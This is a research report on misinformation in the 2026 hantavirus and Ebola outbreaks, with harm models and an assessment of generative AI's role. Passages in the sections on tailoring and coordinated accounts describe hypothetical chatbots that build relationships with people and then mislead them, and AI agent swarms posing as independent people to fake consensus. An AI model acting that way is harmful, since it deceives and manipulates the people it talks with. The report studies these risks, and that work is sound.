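Hantaviruses infect people mainly through contact with rodents. On 2 May 2026, WHO reported a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius, and false claims about it soon spread across Europe. Some people said that the outbreak was staged and that an American influencer who documented it on board was a paid actor. Others said that hantavirus was a side effect of the COVID-19 vaccine, or that drug companies had created the virus and already had a vaccine ready.

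EDMO reports that users passed off AI-generated images of the events as real, but it gives no count of the images or their views.

For other items, the role of AI is unclear. One was a map that supposedly showed hantavirus cases worldwide. The German fact-checking organisation Correctiv concluded that the map didn't show hantavirus cases. EDMO lists it among the stories that spread fear but doesn't attribute it to AI, and somebody could have made it without AI by putting a new caption on an existing map.

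Nehring and Sittig describe fake front pages in which Western news outlets appeared to report a widespread outbreak in France. Channels linked to Matryoshka, a Russian disinformation operation, distributed them. The pages are a clear example of borrowed source credibility, because they present a false claim as the work of a trusted newspaper. Image-editing software alone could have produced them, and Nehring and Sittig don't say which tools the operation used.

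Most of the other claims had already circulated during COVID-19, including the "plandemic" story, the warnings of lockdowns and mass vaccination, and the promotion of ivermectin, vitamin D and zinc. The share of fact-checks about COVID-19 rose by two percentage points in May, to 4%, and EDMO thinks hantavirus was the likely reason. The share about AI-made content fell by three points in the same month.

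That fall shows that a new outbreak can set off a wave of health falsehoods without raising the overall AI share, since people can repeat old claims without using AI. It isn't evidence that hantavirus falsehoods rarely used AI, because hantavirus was a small part of what fact-checkers covered that month.

This is fairly encouraging for detection by claim matching. A list of false COVID-19 claims from 2020 and 2021 would have covered much of what people said about hantavirus, but not the map or the false report that France had closed its schools because of the outbreak.

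### Ebola in Congo since May 2026

The Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in May 2026 is the closest comparison with 2014, because it is the same kind of disease, became an international emergency, and has been very large. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a less common species of Ebola virus. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces by 2 December, more than three times as many cases as in the North Kivu outbreak.

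Most of the evidence about falsehoods comes from the first two months, when the outbreak was much smaller. Ituri province had eight confirmed cases when WHO declared the emergency on 17 May, and the country had about 1,750 infections by the second week of July. WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August, and the number has more than doubled since.

Gounder searched for Ebola videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in the 48 hours after the first confirmed reports on 15 May. The search found 640 videos with more than 68 million views. A separate search for phrases such as "ebola bioweapon" and "ebola cure" found 50 videos with 2.6 million views.

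It is probably a coincidence that 50 divided by 640, about 8%, is almost the same as the share of false or partly false posts in the American Ebola sample from 2014. Coders read and judged the 2014 posts, whereas the second search only matched certain phrases. It could have picked up videos that debunked the bioweapon claim, and it may well have missed the supplement advertisement, which included the line "What virus will they come up with next to scare you?" but none of the phrases that Gounder lists.

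Videos from the second search averaged about 52,000 views, roughly half the 106,000 average in the general search. In those two days, at least, videos that used the language of conspiracy theories and secret cures didn't get more views on average than other videos about Ebola.

Murmur Intelligence, a South African firm, collected a sample of about 30,000 X posts for Nehring and Sittig. The sample contained mainly factual material, which supports the same conclusion. The false posts they identified from 17 May got few views or reposts, and all seemed to come from American accounts addressing Americans. Nehring and Sittig don't give the share of posts in the sample that were false, so it can't be compared with the 2014 percentages.

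On 25 May, the fact-checking site Balobaki Check reported on viral French-language TikTok videos claiming that Congo's president had paid a virologist to create Ebola for political purposes. A sample of X posts would have missed these videos.

### Attacks on the Ebola response

False claims also circulated alongside violence. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, identified 12 cases in which people resisted Ebola control measures, and confirmed seven of them with social media footage. The cases included attacks on treatment centres, assaults on health workers and attempts to stop safe burials (Silva and Mwai, 2026, *As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde*). Silva and Mwai think the true number is probably higher, because incidents in remote areas may go unreported.

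In June, Red Cross volunteers were burying someone who had died of Ebola in the city of Bunia when a crowd tried to open the coffin and attacked them with shovels and machetes, injuring four. A rumour that the coffin was empty had been circulating locally and online. One of the injured men, Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, told BBC Verify that some people in the crowd said Ebola didn't exist, while others thought the team had only come to raise money.

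On 1 July, people burned down a treatment centre in Bafwabango, in Ituri province. Local media reported that a police officer died after clashes over the body of someone thought to have had Ebola.

The ActionAid survey found that nearly a third of people at the epicentre doubted that Ebola was real. It doesn't show where these doubts came from, and similar doubts were already common in North Kivu in 2018, before anyone could have seen a convincing AI-made video about Ebola.

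### How much of the Ebola material was AI-made

None of these sources shows how much of the harmful material about Ebola was AI-made. Gounder counted videos and views but didn't record how the videos were made. Nehring and Sittig mention "AI-powered conspiracy channels" among the accounts that posted false claims on the first day of the emergency, but don't say how many such channels there were or how they used AI. BBC Verify counted incidents rather than posts.

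The missing number could be small or large. People were already passing on the rumour about the empty coffin in conversation, along with the claims that health workers were infecting people or harvesting their organs, and none of these needed a picture. But someone could have used a language model to write the script for a video in French or Lingala, and viewers would not be able to tell.

Checking a few videos by hand wouldn't settle the question either. If experts examined the 50 videos from Gounder's second search and found none made by AI, the true share could still be as high as about 6% (3 ÷ 50), even if the videos were a random sample of Ebola falsehoods and the experts never missed AI. A sample of 300 with none would lower that limit to 1%, but it would have to cover the platforms and languages that people in Ituri use.

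To estimate AI's share of the harm, investigators would have to find out what the people who attacked the burial team had seen or heard, and whether they would have acted differently without it. A count of AI-made videos would not show this, and Reuters could not establish it for the killings in Tshopo in 2025.

### What else changed between 2014 and 2026

Even if a careful study found more falsehoods about Ebola in 2026 than in 2014, AI would be only one of several possible reasons for the increase.

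| What changed | How it could increase falsehoods or harm without AI |
|---|---|
| Short video became common | Real speakers can reach people who read little or use few written sources |
| Platforms pay for popular posts | Frightening claims earn money |
| Platforms reduced moderation | False posts stay up longer and reach more people |
| Donors cut aid | Fewer people are available to hear and answer rumours |
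| Trust fell | People are less willing to accept a correction |
| COVID-19 happened | Ready-made claims about vaccines and lockdowns are available |
| The outbreak is in another place | War, language and local politics differ |

Short video is probably the most difficult of these for researchers. The main social media archives from 2014 consist of Twitter posts, and TikTok did not exist yet. All of Gounder's 640 videos came from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. A video of a real pastor or a real supplement seller can be persuasive in ways that a short text can't. If videos persuade more people than text, researchers comparing the two outbreaks could easily attribute that difference to AI.

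Money is another strong candidate explanation. Nehring and Sittig cite an estimate that one person spreading health disinformation in German can earn up to €15,000 a month from sources such as advertising, donations and product sales. EDMO's Irish hub found that X was the main platform amplifying false hantavirus claims, especially through accounts with blue ticks, whose posts X promotes and pays for. Twitter made no such payments in 2014. AI makes this material cheaper to produce, so its effect is hard to separate from that of money, but people could also earn money from falsehoods they made with just a phone and no AI.

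The available comparisons of moderation and trust start too late to show how either has changed since 2014. EDMO says that platforms have abandoned many of the measures they adopted during COVID-19. Those measures did not exist in 2014, so moderation could have weakened between 2021 and 2026 and still be no weaker than it was in 2014. Gounder reports that trust in the media to report health information accurately has fallen by 13 percentage points worldwide since 2019. That global figure is also weak evidence about trust in Ituri, where many people hear about Ebola from neighbours and distrust of the government has local causes.

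Aid cuts could affect both the rumours and the disease. According to Gounder, the American aid agency USAID funded and coordinated a central part of every major US response to Ebola. It has since lost funding, and WHO's network for monitoring rumours in Africa has lost staff. With fewer people working in villages, a false claim can spread for longer before responders hear of it, and patients may wait longer for care.

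The number of deaths is a poor measure of the effect of disinformation. WHO reports that health workers have been following up 79% to 84% of people exposed to Ebola each week, below the target of 95%. It attributes the shortfall to insecurity, lack of resources, poor transport, weak mobile networks, people's movements and fear in the community. Rumours may contribute to that fear, but the other problems would let the virus spread even if everyone believed the official advice.

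A comparison within the 2026 outbreak would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers could compare how far AI-made and human-made posts spread, and how people respond to them, when the posts repeat the same claim on the same platform in the same week. The changes since 2014 would affect both groups about equally, although people who use AI might still differ from people who don't. Drolsbach and colleagues did part of such a comparison when they adjusted for the month of each post and the size of the account.

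## Estimating harm from the record: source credibility and volume

Comparing AI-made and human-made posts in the same outbreak could show which kind spreads further and which kind people believe more. An estimate of harm also has to include what people do afterwards and how much damage it causes:

harm = views × share of views that persuade × chance that a persuaded person acts × damage per act

Volume mainly affects the number of views, and source credibility mainly affects the share that persuade.

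### What researchers know about each factor

| Factor | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Platform data | The 2009 and 2014 archives record posts and reposts, not views |
| Share of views that persuade | Experiments | Most measure stated intentions, and few take place in an outbreak |
| Chance that a persuaded person acts | Almost none for outbreak rumours | Researchers rarely observe the decision itself |
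| Damage per act | Field reports of deaths and injuries | Nobody knows how many people acted without coming to harm |

The salt-water rumour in Nigeria shows why damage per act is hard to estimate. Two people reportedly died and 20 went to hospital, but nobody counted how many drank the salt water. The death rate would be one in 100 if 200 people drank it, but one in 10,000 if 20,000 did.

AI chatbots make harm harder to estimate because their conversations are private. DeVerna and colleagues, in their article on invisible AI health risks, contrast chatbots with medicines. When a drug harms someone, an adverse-event report enters a public record, and enough reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would have noticed. They recommend similar reporting for chatbots. That would help, but investigators would also need to know how many people got the same advice and were not harmed.

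The formula also oversimplifies the process. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats exposure, belief, intention to share, changed behaviour and clinical harm as separate levels of evidence, and describes the stages between exposure and harm as "sequential but not necessarily mandatory". Someone who doubts a rumour may still drink the salt water just in case, and the formula would not count them.

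Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose each of the four could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the estimate of harm could easily be off by a factor of nine, and if they all go in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 81.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that false posts get two million views, that one view in 1,000 persuades someone, and that one in ten of those persuaded does something harmful. The result is 200 harmful acts:

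2,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 200

Suppose AI lets someone publish ten times as many posts. The effect depends on how many extra views those posts get. A more credible source, such as a convincing fake doctor, might also double the share of views that persuade someone.

| | Views | Harmful acts | Harmful acts if persuasion doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 2 million | 200 | 400 |
| Ten times the posts, views rise by a fifth | 2.4 million | 240 | 480 |
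| Ten times the posts, views rise in proportion | 20 million | 2,000 | 4,000 |

If publishing ten times as many posts raises views by only a fifth, it matters far less than making the posts twice as persuasive, but it matters more if views also rise tenfold. We can't tell how much views have risen just from the number of posts.

The example also shows that estimating how much AI changes harm may be easier than estimating the total. If AI doesn't affect the chance of acting or the damage per act, those two factors cancel out when we compare harm with and without it. If views rose by a fifth and persuasion doubled, harm would be 2.4 times as great, whatever the original total. The factors don't cancel if people use AI to spread more dangerous claims, such as advice to drink something poisonous instead of bathing in it.

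The figure of one in 1,000 may be too low. In the experiments by Allen, Watts and Rand, one false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. If that meant 15 people in 1,000 changed their minds, the original posts would lead to 3,000 harmful acts. But the same average could also mean that many people became slightly less sure and hardly any changed their decision.

The formula treats every view and every act separately, so it can't distinguish 20 million people who each see one post from one million who each see 20. It also leaves out contagion, which epidemic models can include. A person who takes fewer precautions after seeing a post may infect others who never saw it.

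### A model of advice and infection

Brainard and Hunter (2020), in *Misinformation making a disease outbreak worse*, simulated 1,600 people who move around, meet each other and share health advice. They ran the model for norovirus, influenza and mpox. It works in three stages:

1. Each simulated person takes effective precautions some of the time, 50% on average. An infection can pass between two people who meet if neither takes enough precautions. Without any advice in circulation, the researchers adjusted the model to match published estimates of how each disease spreads. For influenza, each case infects about 1.47 others at the start.
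2. Advice then begins to circulate, half of it good and half bad. The model gives a randomly chosen person a piece of advice 138 times an hour, and that person may pass it on to a few contacts. Good advice makes people take precautions more often, and bad advice makes them do so less often, by the same amount.
3. The researchers then reduce the share of bad advice, or make some people immune to it, and look for the point at which the outbreak is no worse than it was without any advice.

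In the second stage, the share of people who catch influenza rises from 59% to 83%. Brainard and Hunter chose the size of the effect in advance, so this rise is not an estimate of the harm from misinformation. They adjusted how strongly people respond to advice until each influenza or norovirus case infected 40% more people. For influenza, each piece of advice had to change how often people took precautions by about one percentage point. They say they chose 40% for convenience, and that reliable figures for the effect of misinformation on risky behaviour are generally lacking.

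In the third stage, cutting bad advice from 50% to about 40% of all advice cancelled its effect for all three diseases. So did making roughly 20% to 25% of people immune to it, although the mpox results were less precise. When only 10% of the advice was bad, 13% of people caught influenza, far fewer than with no advice. In this model, good advice prevents many infections, and much of the damage from bad advice comes from offsetting that benefit.

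If good and bad advice balance at 60 to 40, each piece of bad advice must have about 1.5 times the total effect of a piece of good advice. People in the model respond equally strongly to both, so the difference presumably comes from sharing. Brainard and Hunter used Twitter data to make false advice four times as likely to be shared. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false news was only 70% more likely to be shared after adjusting for differences between accounts, and other studies found no gap or the reverse. With a smaller gap, the balance would probably be closer to 50 to 50. The results for the three diseases may also agree only because the same rules for advice apply to all three, as the researchers acknowledge.

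The model's most useful feature for AI is its dependence on the mix of good and bad advice. If bad advice became ten times as common and people saw good and bad advice in proportion to supply, an even mix would become 91% bad. The main results don't cover mixes with more than 50% bad advice.

### A model built from Twitter and mobile phone data

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, used real data to decide who was misinformed and whom they might meet. Their data included almost 26 million posts about COVID-19 vaccines by two million American Twitter users in 2021. They counted users as misinformed if they had shared links to low-credibility news sites. Other users became misinformed if retweets connected them to enough misinformed users, with the threshold varied from 1 to 20.

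They then built a simulated population of about 20 million people, using voting records and mobile phone data to match where people lived and travelled. Each person had an average of 25 contacts. A simplified version of the model has two main equations:

new infections among misinformed people = β<sub>M</sub> × S<sub>M</sub> × I

new infections among everyone else = β<sub>O</sub> × S<sub>O</sub> × I

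S is the share of the population in each group that can still catch the disease, I is the total share currently infected, and β is the rate at which each group catches it. Infected people recover after five days on average. Because I includes both groups, misinformed people also endanger those who follow official advice.

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 1 made infections peak about two weeks earlier and six times as high. Over the whole epidemic, another 14% of the population became infected, equivalent to nearly 47 million Americans. This was a relative increase of 32%, so roughly 44% of people caught the disease with a threshold of 20 and 58% with a threshold of 1.

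These results depend heavily on the assumed chance of transmission per contact, which was 100% for misinformed people and 1% for everyone else. At 1%, with 25 contacts and five days of infection, each case would infect about 1.25 others, barely enough for an epidemic to grow. At 100%, a misinformed person catches the disease on first contact with an infected person. A hundredfold difference is far more than anyone should expect from reading false posts, since many misinformed people still take some precautions and many well-informed people take few. DeVerna and colleagues call the values "somewhat arbitrary" and present the result as a bound on the harm. They also assume that exposure to misinformation causes risky behaviour, which surveys have struggled to establish.

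Another estimate they cite is much lower, attributing at least 198,000 COVID-19 cases and 2,800 deaths in Canada to misinformation between March and November 2021. Scaled to the American population, that would be about 1.7 million cases. The two models cover different periods and were built to answer different questions, but a gap of more than 25 times shows that the 47 million figure is of little use for estimating the likely harm.

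The two Twitter scenarios start from the same false posts and differ only in the threshold, the number of misinformed connections it takes to mislead someone. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of resistance to persuasion, but not the effect of more posts. To adapt the model to AI-generated disinformation, researchers could add fake accounts to represent greater volume and lower the threshold to represent greater credibility, but they would need measurements to decide how many accounts to add and how far to lower the threshold.

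*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) uses epidemic-style equations to model how misinformation spreads, with emotional tone, engagement and mental effort affecting the speed. In one dataset of emotional falsehoods, the model reproduced a short-lived rumour that reached 38% of users by day 45. It doesn't model disease, so its results would still have to be combined with evidence on behaviour to estimate harm.

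### Whether more posts bring more views

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Falsehoods were already easy to make, and most of them go unnoticed. The main difficulty is reaching people, and AI does little to reduce it. People who read a lot of misinformation tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions, and they can already find plenty of it. AI doesn't give them more time to read, so extra posts mostly compete for the same attention.

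The Facebook vaccine data fit this argument fairly well. Links from low-credibility sites got only 5.1% of the views, according to MIT Sloan, and flagged falsehoods got far fewer, though partly because Facebook limited their reach.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that generative AI did not have the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but elections are a poor guide to outbreaks. Voters usually know the main parties and have months to hear from them. A new disease can create a sudden demand for answers that nobody has yet. In the H7N9 outbreak, people asked about a snack for two weeks before the false answer appeared. An AI-written falsehood that appears during such a gap might get many more views than another post about a familiar conspiracy theory.

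Extra false posts can still do harm when people's attention is limited. If people read the same number of posts as before and more of them are false, they see less true advice. Brainard and Hunter's model suggests that this loss could matter a great deal, but the harm formula omits it.

The best real-world evidence of AI's effect on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with links to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles around 20 September 2023, after copying them almost word for word. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busier period before the change. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

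The study measured articles rather than views, so it can't settle the argument about attention, but it does suggest that volume and credibility are connected. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, while its operators used it to spread a few carefully invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated one of these, about yachts that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought. A fake medical news site could work the same way, publishing hundreds of dull, accurate articles alongside one that promotes a false cure.

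### Local languages and personal tailoring

The argument that people can already find all the misinformation they want is based mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. In a language with little online health information, cheap AI-written posts could fill a gap.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, examine this possibility in Africa. AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes convincing falsehoods harder to produce but also makes automated moderation and fact-checking less reliable. People spreading disinformation can get around the models' weakness by using French, mixing languages or asking local speakers to correct the text, so a small language offers only partial protection.

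Online claims also have limited direct reach in Africa. An estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. But many journalists, teachers and religious leaders are online, and they may repeat a claim on the radio or in person. Their listeners may not know that it came from a fake account, and an online correction may never reach them. A view count would leave out these listeners. For an Ebola rumour in eastern Congo, a post with 500 views could matter more than one with 50,000 if a popular pastor is among the 500 viewers.

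The evidence on personal tailoring has changed more since 2023. Simon, Altay and Mercier noted that targeted political messages had small effects. They set aside the idea that chatbots might build relationships with people and then mislead them, because they considered it speculative. Later conversation experiments suggest that tailoring is more dangerous when people ask a chatbot for advice than when they scroll past a post. Conversations with a chatbot also don't compete for space in a feed, so the argument about limited attention applies less to them.

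### Coordinated accounts and overloaded fact-checkers

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that groups of AI agents could pose as many independent people and create the impression of a consensus. Even posts that repeatedly reach the same readers might then do harm, because each would seem to confirm the others.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested part of this idea with 1,200 people. They used an AI model to reword messages that many accounts had copied and pasted in two American disinformation campaigns, including one that promoted the COVID-19 conspiracy video "Plandemic". Compared with a control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim. Identical posts had no significant effect on this, but the difference between reworded and identical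 posts wasn't significant either.

Seeing the reworded posts did not significantly increase belief overall. Belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans than Democrats, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Most participants already doubted the claims, and repetition increases belief most when people don't know whether something is true. The effect on perceived agreement was also larger among people who knew less about the subject. Repeated posts about an unfamiliar disease might therefore have more influence than they did in this experiment, though these results don't show how much more.

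People were less willing to share posts when the posts were identical, whereas reworded ones had no clear effect on sharing. Rewording also got posts past the AI-text detectors the team tried. AI may therefore help a coordinated campaign mostly by making it less obvious. As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale, and they expect people working with AI to be the more immediate problem.

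A campaign could also send a large volume of material to fact-checkers instead of the public. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes a pro-Russian operation that sent journalists and fact-checkers more than 700 emails after September 2024 and spread nearly 600 fake items, many of them AI-made or deceptively edited. The fakes used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

Fact-checkers in southeastern Europe seem to have coped with the emails. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, a Croatian fact-checker recalls that the first few looked like genuine enquiries, but colleagues then warned each other and the repetitive messages became easy to ignore. The article seems to date from early 2025, so it can't show how they handled later material. Still, European fact-checkers in EDMO's network publish about 1,500 checks a month, so 600 fakes over a longer period shouldn't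 overwhelm them if they share the work.

A thousand different claims about local clinics would be much harder to handle than a thousand rewordings of one claim, which need only one refutation. They would be especially hard for the few people who monitor rumours in eastern Congo. On the available evidence, a tenfold rise in posts on a large English-language platform would probably bring much less than a tenfold rise in views. There is no comparable evidence for posts about a new disease in a language with few speakers, so any estimate for that case should give a wide range.

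### Forged experts and suspicion of true advice

AI can make a false claim more persuasive by attributing it to someone people trust. *Generative AI and health misinformation: a lifecycle-based communication framework* (2026) argues that AI's imitations of expert language may make it harder to tell real authority from invented authority, and could eventually weaken public trust in health institutions. Simon, Altay and Mercier were less worried in 2023, because people could already make convincing fakes with image-editing software and AI can improve reliable content too. They calculate that, because reliable content is much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to benefit more overall.

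That calculation is about the overall mix of news, and a single fake can still do serious damage. A forged video of the doctor who leads a country's Ebola response could do so just by persuading some people to avoid a treatment centre, even if it didn't make misinformation more appealing in general.

Such a fake could also do harm after people learn about it, if they start to doubt the real doctor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that true advice gets 20 million views and one view in 1,000 leads to a useful precaution, for a total of 20,000. If suspicion reduced the response by 1%, 200 precautions would be lost, as many as the harmful acts in the original example. Missing a precaution may do less damage than drinking salt water, but true advice has such a large audience that even a small loss of trust could matter.

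Experiments give mixed evidence that this happens. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also describes research showing that people become distrustful when they believe that only some of the content around them is AI-made. Social media during an outbreak would fit that description.

But suspicion of labelled content doesn't necessarily spread to other content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a large British survey experiment, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects on people's interest in it, support for the policy it described and general concern about misinformation. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers could barely tell which unlabelled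 posts AI had altered and, when unsure, assumed a person had written them. If people behave the same way in an outbreak, they may be too trusting of fakes rather than too suspicious of real advice.

Warnings could make the situation worse. The warnings that Spearing and colleagues tested lowered general trust in AI text but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. A health agency that uses AI to translate its leaflets could therefore lose readers' trust while the false claims keep their effect.

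Suspicion can also help people deny something true. For example, an official could dismiss a genuine video of an empty treatment centre as AI-made. Simon, Altay and Mercier consider this a limited risk because the success of such denials depends more on partisanship and existing trust than on technology. In North Kivu, where few people trusted the government even before AI video, an official's denial might convince hardly anyone. A fake video of a trusted local nurse could do more damage because the nurse has more trust to lose.

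These experiments were short and took place outside outbreaks, so they can't show what months of exposure to fake doctors would do. A more direct test would be to survey people regularly during an outbreak. If a fake video of a well-known health official were discovered in that time, researchers could compare how many people followed the official's real advice before and after the discovery, and check whether trust in other officials also changed.
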